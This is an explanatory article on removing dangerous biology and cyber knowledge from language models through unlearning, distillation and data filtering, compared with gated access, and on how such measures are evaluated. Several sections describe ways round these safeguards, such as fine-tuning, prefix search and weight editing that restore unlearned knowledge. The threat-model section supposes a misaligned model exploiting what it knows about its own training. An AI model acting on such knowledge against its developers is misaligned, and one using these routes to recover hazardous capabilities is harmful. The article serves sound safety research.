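# Deleting dangerous knowledge from AI models or keeping it behind access controls

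## Dual-use knowledge and the two ways to restrict it

Dual-use knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of it from the papers, textbooks and code in their training text. A developer worried that such a model could help someone make a weapon has two broad options. It can make sure the model lacks the knowledge, or it can keep the knowledge in the model and control who can use it.

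Good and bad uses often depend on nearly the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains the limits the AI company placed on one of its most capable models, gives two examples. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, exists because scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A model that knew nothing about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would be little help with either kind of work.

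### The same question from two people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a grey zone between plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests. The harmfulness of a request in this zone depends on who asks and why, so it can't be judged from the wording alone. The paper's example is "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs the answer to decide what the vaccine should present to the immune system, but so does someone who wants a virus to evade immunity.

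A safeguard based only on text has to treat both people alike. If it refuses, the vaccine designer faces an over-refusal, which means a legitimate request is refused or downgraded. Answering would also give the other person the information, and a plainly harmful project can depend on many such innocent-looking questions. Checking the rest of the conversation for clues is of limited help, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials outside the chat.

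### How a model stores what it knows

A language model holds its knowledge in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After billions of words, the model can correctly complete a sentence about antibodies, but each fact it has learned is spread over many weights that also encode other facts, so no one can find that fact in one place and delete it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, identifies this entanglement as a key reason why erasing knowledge is hard, because changing one piece of information can damage others.

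*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts connect to one another inside a model. At first, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between connection strength and recall. After further training that pushed the weights away from unwanted text, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that training against one fact also changed the weights it shared with connected facts.

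In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a controlled test of whether erasing a subject does more damage to other knowledge when the two share more structure. They trained six small models of 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for the dangerous subject, and varied how much structure biology shared with everything else. Then they erased biology from all six by three standard methods. At the same level of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the cleanly separated models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, the difference was only 1.3-fold and the error bars overlapped. Adjacent knowledge, the harmless knowledge closest to the target (here medicine, chemistry and earth science), took more damage than distant subjects.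 The models are tiny by current standards, and the training procedure may have changed more than entanglement, but the effect went in the same direction with all three methods.

A developer can delete too much knowledge and still not delete enough to remove a dangerous capability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild an erased capability, such as a chemical synthesis, by recombining harmless knowledge it still has.

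### Removal and conditional access

Removal covers any method meant to leave the model without the knowledge, either by never teaching it or by erasing it later. Conditional access covers any method that keeps the knowledge but allows its use only when some condition holds. The gate is the mechanism that checks the condition, and it can be inside the model or outside it.

| Method | What it changes | Type |
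|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: taking chosen material out of the training text | Training data | Removal |
| Unlearning: further training of a finished model to erase chosen knowledge | Weights | Removal |
| Removable parts: steering the knowledge into a separable part of the model during training | Weights | Removal if the developer deletes the part; conditional access if approved users keep it |
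| Refusal training: teaching the model to turn down requests that look harmful | Behaviour | Conditional access, with the model itself judging the request |
| Hidden token: teaching the model to use the knowledge only when a secret marker is in the input | Behaviour | Conditional access |
| Classifiers and user checks: screening requests, answers and identities | The service around the model | Conditional access |

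Refusal training and hidden tokens also alter the weights, but the table lists them under behaviour because they leave the knowledge in place and change only when the model uses it. The classifier in the last row is a separate, usually smaller AI system that sorts requests or answers into allowed and restricted.

The two families overlap more than the table shows. Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods mask knowledge without removing it, so a developer who uses one has unintentionally built an access control, and probably a weak one. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, suggest serving an unlearned model to the general public and the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

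### Four threats

How well any of this protects depends on what the other side can do.

The most limited adversary is a user who can only send requests to the service and read its responses, and who has to find inputs that get past the safeguards. Li and colleagues built their unlearning method mainly for this case. They argue that getting past the safeguards gains the user nothing if the model no longer has the knowledge.

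Someone who can fine-tune the model is harder to stop. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Some developers offer it as a service even for closed-weight models, whose weights never leave the company, so customers can change weights they cannot see. Because fine-tuning can bring erased knowledge back, researchers use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune a model on a limited amount of data and see how much of the removed knowledge returns.

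A person who holds a copy of the weights has even more freedom. They may have stolen the copy or simply downloaded it, since developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run and change. The classifiers and identity checks in the developer's service no longer apply, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability to modify a model arbitrarily as the defining challenge for open-weight safety.

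The fourth threat is that a model acting on its own could use its dangerous knowledge to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. The relevant knowledge here extends beyond weapons. Barez and colleagues discuss erasing what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train it, because a model with misaligned goals could exploit that knowledge. Checking the user's identity does little against this threat, because the user may not have asked the model to do anything harmful.

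### WMDP, MMLU and what they miss

To tell whether removal has worked, researchers need a measure of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. In the standard set-up, the scoring software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates as most probable, rather than having the model write an answer.

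Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook facts that everyone wants to keep, and the highest is instructions for weapons. The questions in their benchmark, WMDP, cover the level in between, expert topics such as reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from genetic material). They assumed that a model without the middle level would also lack the highest. To test this, they used 122 biology questions they had left out of the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one subject.

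A low WMDP score alone is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a badly damaged model will also score about 25 per cent, the level of chance. Researchers therefore also report the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. *ICCU* (2026) proposes another unlearning method and uses MMLU, which it describes as roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, to check for damage to other knowledge. The ideal result is a WMDP score near chance and an unchanged MMLU score.

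Even then, the average can hide the loss that matters most. When Li and colleagues erased hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, but its score on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting school and college biology separately from the non-biological subjects.

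The pairing is still in use, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026). But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part, with no knowledge of biology. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. Multiple-choice scores are also an uncertain guide to what a model can write. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that facts a model acquires in multiple-choice form may turn up late, or never, when the model has to complete a sentence.

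A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one. Li and colleagues say that a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning needed to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose evaluation includes the chemistry questions, adds that these questions do not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. WMDP is nearly useless for measuring the success of conditional access, because the model is supposed to keep the knowledge. If the tester queries the model directly, it will score just as high with an excellent gate as with none.

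### How large the danger appears

The most direct public evidence on whether AI models help people do dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the day, with safety classifiers off, while the rest had only the internet. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

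This null result is imprecise, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (lower success with AI) to 2.62.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as novices without it, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The gap between computer and laboratory results may exist because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, which a chatbot cannot supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggest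 another explanation. They reviewed the transcripts of the Hong trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments, whereas a 2026 model recommends the right ones. If bad advice was a large part of the barrier, the trial's reassuring result will soon be out of date. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

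In August 2026, Anthropic reached a far less comforting conclusion than the trial did. It judged that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. Both findings can be true, because Hong and colleagues tested beginners using mid-2025 models and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic was assessing a model a year newer and was concerned about sophisticated and state-backed actors, among others. For present models, Anthropic's assessment probably deserves more weight, even though it rests on the company's own testing and the announcement gives no figures for it. Anthropic acted on its assessment by blocking almost all biology queries when it launched the model, at some commercial cost.

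## Erasing knowledge after training, and how it returns

Unlearning is attractive largely because it adds only a little training to a finished model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran twelve unlearning methods on models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, and each run took roughly 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three graphics processors. Training a model of that size from scratch takes a large cluster weeks.

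### What to forget and what to keep

The developer first gathers a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text on which it should behave as before. For the biology part of WMDP, Li and colleagues released a forget set that includes the research papers on which the benchmark's questions are based. They also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, using keywords to screen out anything close to the questions. Researchers often use Wikipedia articles instead of this retain set for the training itself.

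Training then minimises a total with two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha_f\, L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants, and training changes the model's weights to reduce that number. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is large while the model still does well on the forget set, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ grows when the model's behaviour on the retain set drifts. The developer chooses the positive numbers $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$, which set how much each part counts. Without the retain part, the quickest way to make the model forget virology would be to destroy all its other abilities too.

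Neither collection defines the dangerous capability. Research on unlearning developed mainly around privacy and data removal, as Barez and colleagues note. The task there is fairly clear. When someone asks a company to delete their records, those records are the forget set, and the ideal result is the model that would have been trained without them. Nobody has a comparable set of records for the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, which may need much broader changes to the weights.

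Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can work against other safety measures. A model that can't tell a dangerous pathogen from a harmless one will also struggle to recognize when a user is asking about the dangerous one.

### Sending the model's activations off course

The method that most later work uses as its yardstick is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next. RMU picks one fairly early layer and trains the model so that forget text produces meaningless activations there, while retain text produces the same activations as before. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write out the loss, which in slightly simpler notation is

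$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ is the set of weights that training adjusts.
- $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget set and the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts $x$ from the set written beneath it.
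- $h_\theta(x)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer when the model in training reads $x$.
- $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model.
- $u$ is a random direction, a list of random numbers as long as the activations and scaled to length one.
- $c$ is a positive number that sets how far along $u$ the activations should go.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.
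- $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain part.

The forget part is zero when every forget text produces the same arbitrary activations, $c\,u$, and the retain part is zero when the activations for the other texts haven't changed. Typical settings are layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, so the retain part is weighted heavily.

The direction carries no meaning, but it has to stay the same throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this on a close variant of RMU that adds $c\,u$ to the original activations instead of replacing them. With one fixed direction, Zephyr-7B's score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP fell from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent. With a new direction at every training step, the score fell only to 53.1 per cent, because successive steps pulled the activations in unrelated directions and cancelled each other out.

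They also tried meaningful directions. A tendency such as refusing requests corresponds roughly to one direction in a model's activations, which researchers can find by comparing activations on suitable pairs of prompts. When Dang and colleagues steered the forget set towards the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B went from refusing 3.8 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions to refusing all of them. Its score on MMLU, the usual check for damage, fell only from 63.8 to 62.5 per cent. A change meant for hazardous text can therefore affect everyday use without the standard check detecting it.

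The way RMU works also gives reason to doubt that it erases knowledge. In the usual set-up, it changes some of the weights in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers (5, 6 and 7). Whatever the later layers store about viruses is still there, but those layers receive noise when the text is about viruses.

### Making the text itself unlikely

Older methods act on the model's output rather than its activations. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary next-word training on the forget set, making that text less and less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get closer to zero, and the weights can keep changing until the model can no longer handle language in general. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score on hazardous biology fell from 69.8 to 24.7 per cent, but its score on unrelated MMLU subjects also fell, from 65.7 to 26.8 per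 cent, which is close to guessing.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adds a brake. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ from the forget set, let $r$ be the probability that the model in training gives to $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

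where $\beta$ is a positive number, usually 0.1. Differentiating shows that each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier, which makes the two methods identical. By the time a passage has become ten billion times less likely than it was (not an extreme figure for a long passage, where the ratios for single words multiply together), the multiplier has dropped to about 0.18. The push fades as the text becomes improbable.

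This keeps the model from collapsing but makes it forget less. On the same Llama model, NPO lowered the score on hazardous biology only to 52.9 per cent, while the score on unrelated subjects stayed at 62.9. RMU did better on both, with 32.9 and 64.7.

### Why a low score does not prove erasure

A score of 33 per cent on hazardous biology measures only how the model currently answers one style of question. A model trained with RMU could score that badly and still hold the facts, because RMU disrupts the activations before the later layers can use them. Researchers use relearning tests to find out whether the facts are still there.

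A simple relearning test is also flawed if the new training text contains the answers. A model that had really lost them would learn them again, so the experimenter would see the same rising scores whether the knowledge had been erased or only hidden.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover unlearned facts without teaching them again. They split the facts that unlearning should have removed into two groups, chosen so that nobody could work out the facts in one group from those in the other. The date of one treaty, for instance, doesn't reveal the date of another. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. Since the fine-tuning never supplied the tested facts, any that the model got right must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning recovered 88 per cent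 of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

Many unlearning experiments first teach a model invented facts, such as the lives of fictitious authors, and then try to remove them. Deeb and Roger also found signs that these experiments make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the main training run, where models learn hazardous biology and chemistry.

### How fast it comes back

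The methods have multiplied since 2024, but the finding has held. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, took versions of Llama-3.1-8B that various methods had unlearned or hardened, fine-tuned them at five different speeds, and counted the training steps until each passed 60 per cent on the biology part of WMDP. At the four faster settings, the RMU model needed between 23 and 40 steps and the NPO model between 40 and 66. A model trained with TAR, a method designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning, needed 66 to 126. The slowest setting was a real obstacle, with RMU still at 55.8 per cent after 510 steps, but an attacker would simply choose another one. (The filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, which had never learned the material, needed 126 steps at the fastest setting.)

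These counts overstate how much knowledge was hidden. The original Llama model, without unlearning, started at 48.2 per cent in this set-up and also passed 60 per cent within 10 to 30 steps. The fine-tuning evidently taught it something new, or at least made it better at the test, so part of the unlearned models' gain was probably new learning too.

Ataee and Triantafillou provide a better control, more or less by accident. They fine-tuned their unlearned models with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. Three of their twelve methods, including ATU, had hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B, so the results for those three show how the same 50 documents affect a model that still has its knowledge.

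| Method applied to Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous biology after unlearning (%) | Unrelated subjects after unlearning (%) | Hazardous biology after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | 65.7 | not tested |
| ATU (almost no effect) | 69.8 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 62.9 | 69.4 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Adaptive RMU (a later variant) | 26.9 | 61.4 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

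The documents raised the ATU model's benchmark score by less than one percentage point and the RMU model's by more than 36. The RMU model is unlikely to have learned that much more from the same material. It most likely still had the knowledge, and 50 documents were enough to make it accessible again.

Relearning raised scores most for the methods that had lowered them most. On Zephyr-7B, RMU had cut the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores to about 26 per cent, and relearning brought it back to 54.2 per cent, against 54.6 for the original model. This is partly because a method that removes little leaves little to relearn. The final scores are more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, five methods had lowered the biology score without badly damaging the model, and after relearning their scores were all between 68.7 and 69.8 per cent, regardless of where they had started.

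Only models that unlearning had badly damaged failed to regain the deleted knowledge, and even that damage did not reliably prevent relearning, since Zephyr-7B treated with gradient ascent regained 0.17. Gradient ascent also badly damaged Llama, as the model's score on unrelated subjects shows, but a developer who looked only at the relearning score might think this was the most robust method in the table.

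Fine-tuning on one unlearned subject can also restore knowledge of another. Dang and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity together in Zephyr-7B, using their variant of RMU with a random direction, then fine-tuned the model on five passages from the cybersecurity forget set. Its cybersecurity score rose from 25.3 to 42.3 per cent, close to the original 43.3. Its biology score rose from 26.8 to 58.1 per cent, against an original 63.9. Five passages about computer security can't teach a model virology, so this result distinguishes hidden knowledge from new knowledge much as Deeb and Roger's design does. A plausible explanation is that unlearning had taught the model a single diversion for both subjects, so undoing it for cybersecurity also undid it for biology.

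Recovery was weaker the other way round, with fine-tuning on five biology passages raising the cybersecurity score from 25.3 to 33.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The versions that used a meaningful direction instead of a random one also resisted the five cybersecurity passages better, scoring 27.6 to 34.3 per cent on biology afterwards. But an attacker who also had the original model could edit the weights directly and bring every one of these versions back above 62 per cent on biology. Such an attacker would have no need to repair the unlearned model, but the result suggests that the knowledge was still in its weights. Dang and colleagues accept that their variants may amount to "superficial masking", which fits Wybitul's view of many unlearning methods as accidental access controls.

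Unlearning holds up much better against attackers who can only send prompts. Dang and colleagues also searched for a prefix that would recover the knowledge when added before a question. After 1,500 rounds of automated search with full access to the weights, the best prefix raised the biology score of the random-direction version from 26.8 to 30.1 per cent. The version steered towards refusal was less resistant, and its score rose from 26.2 to 41.4 per cent. For a closed-weight model whose developer does not sell fine-tuning, unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it may still be useful if it withstands prompts.

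All of this evidence comes from small models. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same methods to Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, most had no effect, and the RMU version scored 83.0 per cent on hazardous biology, compared with 81.5 per cent for the original. Better settings might well have worked, but a developer can't assume that a method tuned on a small model will work on a large one.

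### Making retraining slow

If a little fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer might try to make fine-tuning difficult. Rosati and colleagues worked out the limits of this approach. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The more sharply the loss curves as the weights change, the smaller each step must be to avoid overshooting, and the more steps fine-tuning takes. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases this curvature by stretching a few weight matrices along their main directions, and adds layers that cancel the stretching so that the model's answers stay the same.

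In ordinary use, the model performed about as well as before. When the researchers fine-tuned a protected version of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, it broke down within about ten steps at every training speed they tried. However, they proved that an informed attacker can undo this whole class of defence with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They recommend the defence against accidental or careless misuse but offer no assurance against a determined attacker. The knowledge is still in the weights, and the defence only makes it harder to reach.

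### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Unlearning can also fail by removing harmless knowledge. An early case was Li and colleagues' RMU model, whose score on MMLU virology fell to the level of guessing. Ataee and Triantafillou built their evaluation, TRIAGE, around this problem. It compares target knowledge, adjacent knowledge and unrelated knowledge, while most tests compare only two kinds of material.

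RMU reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 48 per cent of its original value on the target and by 28 per cent on adjacent questions. Accuracy fell more in cybersecurity than in biology. Models that unlearning had barely altered answered about 80 of the 100 MMLU computer-security questions correctly, compared with 58 for the RMU model and 32 for the adaptive variant. On virology, the RMU model answered 81 of 166 questions correctly, only slightly fewer than the roughly 88 for the barely altered models. RMU therefore does not always cause the collapse that Li and colleagues saw on Zephyr-7B.

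Training on the 50 relearning documents restored both the adjacent and the hazardous scores to their original levels. Unlearning had apparently suppressed the harmless knowledge in the same way as the hazardous knowledge, without erasing it. This is a poor tradeoff for a developer of an open-weight model, because honest users download a damaged model that an attacker can repair in minutes.

TRIAGE also measures how sensitive the loss on each kind of text is to every weight in the model, and how much unlearning changes that pattern. RMU shifted the pattern by 7.1 per cent for the target, 6.0 per cent for adjacent text and 0.2 per cent for general text. It therefore changed the pattern for biology and computing far more than for everything else, but only slightly more for dangerous biology than for ordinary biology. These figures are a poor guide to lost accuracy, because across the twelve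 methods the gap between target and adjacent text on this measure had almost no correlation with the corresponding gap in test scores.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the neighbouring knowledge by restricting the changes unlearning can make to the model. The method needs harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones; for example, a question about checking a security patch resembles one about exploiting the flaw. It runs 2,076 of these through the model, records the activations that enter certain weight matrices in the last quarter of the layers, and finds the main directions along which they vary. It then confines unlearning to the remaining directions. In a preliminary check with 100 questions, only 8 per cent of the dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation.

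Let $V$ be a matrix whose columns are those main directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The matrix

$$P = I - V V^{\top}$$

removes from any activation $h$ the part that lies along them ($I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $V^{\top}$ is $V$ with its rows and columns swapped). Unlearning may add to the original weights only a change of the form $\Delta W P$, where $\Delta W$ is whatever gradient ascent on the forget set produces. If a harmless question gives an activation that lies entirely along the protected directions, then $Ph = 0$ and therefore $\Delta W P h = 0$, so the change has no effect on it. The guarantee is exact for such activations and covers nothing outside them, which leaves out the remaining 5 per cent of the variation and any harmless question unlike those in the sample.

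On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hazardous questions that the model was willing to answer fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, while it still answered every harmless counterpart. The figure for harmless questions counts only whether the model answered, not whether the answers were still good. The score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP barely moved, from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before, did not start refusing afterwards. On Granite-4.2-3B the hazardous score did fall, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but the general MMLU score also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3.

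The method also appeared to resist relearning over 100 steps of fine-tuning, but unlearning had lowered the score by only about one percentage point, so there was almost nothing to relearn. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or NPO. For now it looks like a careful way to add refusals near a difficult boundary, and so a form of conditional access.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

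In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the best case that unlearning can lead to real removal. They began with an idealised experiment, training a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate the outputs of one that had never seen the material. The two models then behaved alike, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back in the imitator. Training on outputs had changed the model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, which suggests that a better forget loss won't solve the problem by itself.

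Their remedy is to discard the old weights and use distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts with random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those show no knowledge of virology, it can't pick up the virology hidden in the teacher's weights. Retraining the student to recover the removed knowledge proved much harder.

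Unlearning was attractive mostly because it took little computing, but distilling into a new model is itself a large training run. Lee and colleagues reduce the computing needed with a version they call UNDO, which partly scrambles a copy of the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then distils the original unlearned model into that copy. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. That is still far more computing than 15 minutes on three processors.

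The result at that setting comes from small artificial tasks in language and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to the real problem. The student presumably inherits the teacher's faults as well, so if unlearning has damaged the teacher's knowledge of ordinary virology, the student will also be bad at it, and the missing knowledge will be gone rather than suppressed.

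Distillation has one practical advantage over leaving the material out from the start. Perfect filtering requires sorting all the training text, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of it. A developer who already has a trained model and no reliable way to sort trillions of words might reasonably pay for distillation.

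## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Distillation is meant to remove hidden knowledge after a model has learned it. A developer that hasn't trained its model yet can take the more direct approach of filtering dangerous text out of the training data. Filtering applies mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. Pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to do almost all the filtering.

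### From a definition to a filtered model

The developer starts by defining the dangerous subject, and every later step depends on that definition. O'Brien and colleagues defined it by example, using the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set released with WMDP. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Rathi and Radford (2026) only had the budget for models too small to show dangerous abilities, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. Their definition of medicine includes virology, neurology and medical genetics but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare. Another team could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

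A program then scores the documents. O'Brien and colleagues first used a language model to extract key terms from their example documents, then searched the whole collection for those terms, which takes little computing. About 91.6 per cent of pretraining documents passed without further checks because they contained too few of the terms. The researchers could then use a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, to identify which of the rest were really about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

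Next, the developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Suppose that a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 on hazardous biology and 9,000 on harmless biology, and that the classifier never confuses biology with anything else. With invented but plausible scores, the choice might look like this:

| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless biology documents lost |
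|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 5,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 300 more hazardous documents and 1,600 more harmless ones, or about five harmless documents for each hazardous one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 removes only 90 more hazardous documents and 3,600 more harmless ones, or 40 for each. The ratio rises because the last hazardous documents look most like ordinary science.

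Researchers describe this trade-off with two fractions. Recall, $R$, is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision, $P$, is the share of removed documents that really were hazardous. A common way to combine them is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.67 at the highest threshold, 0.49 at the middle one and 0.27 at the lowest. A developer who maximised F1 would therefore choose the 0.9 threshold and train the model on 400 hazardous documents. Rathi and Radford used the F1-maximising threshold for their main results, which is reasonable for a study of medicine. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strongest filter skips the classifier and discards everything that the keyword search flags.

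A high F1 score doesn't guarantee a good filter either. Chen and colleagues compared six scoring methods, from searching for particular names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, to judge each document. Sonnet had the highest F1 on their test documents, 0.96, and a small model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on the documents the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because their test documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike real web pages.

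Finally, the developer trains a model on what remains, usually after making up for the missing text. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool of text so that their filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text when training their filtered models. For one version, they also replaced some of the removed documents with biology texts that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the data about the same.

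### How much knowledge filtering removes

The three studies differ in subject, scale and tests, so their results don't form a ranking.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (weights) | 6.9 billion | "Medium", with no figure given | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Subject removed | Hazardous biology | CBRN weapons | Medicine |
| Amount removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents with the strongest filter | Not given | 18% of documents, or only the medical words |
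| Effect on the removed subject | Chance level when the model saw no answer options, smaller effect on multiple choice | From 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | About chance on two medical exams |
| Effect on other subjects | No apparent loss outside biology | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology when removing words, none further away |
| After fine-tuning | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Not tested | Strongest version needed 13 times as much text as RMU |

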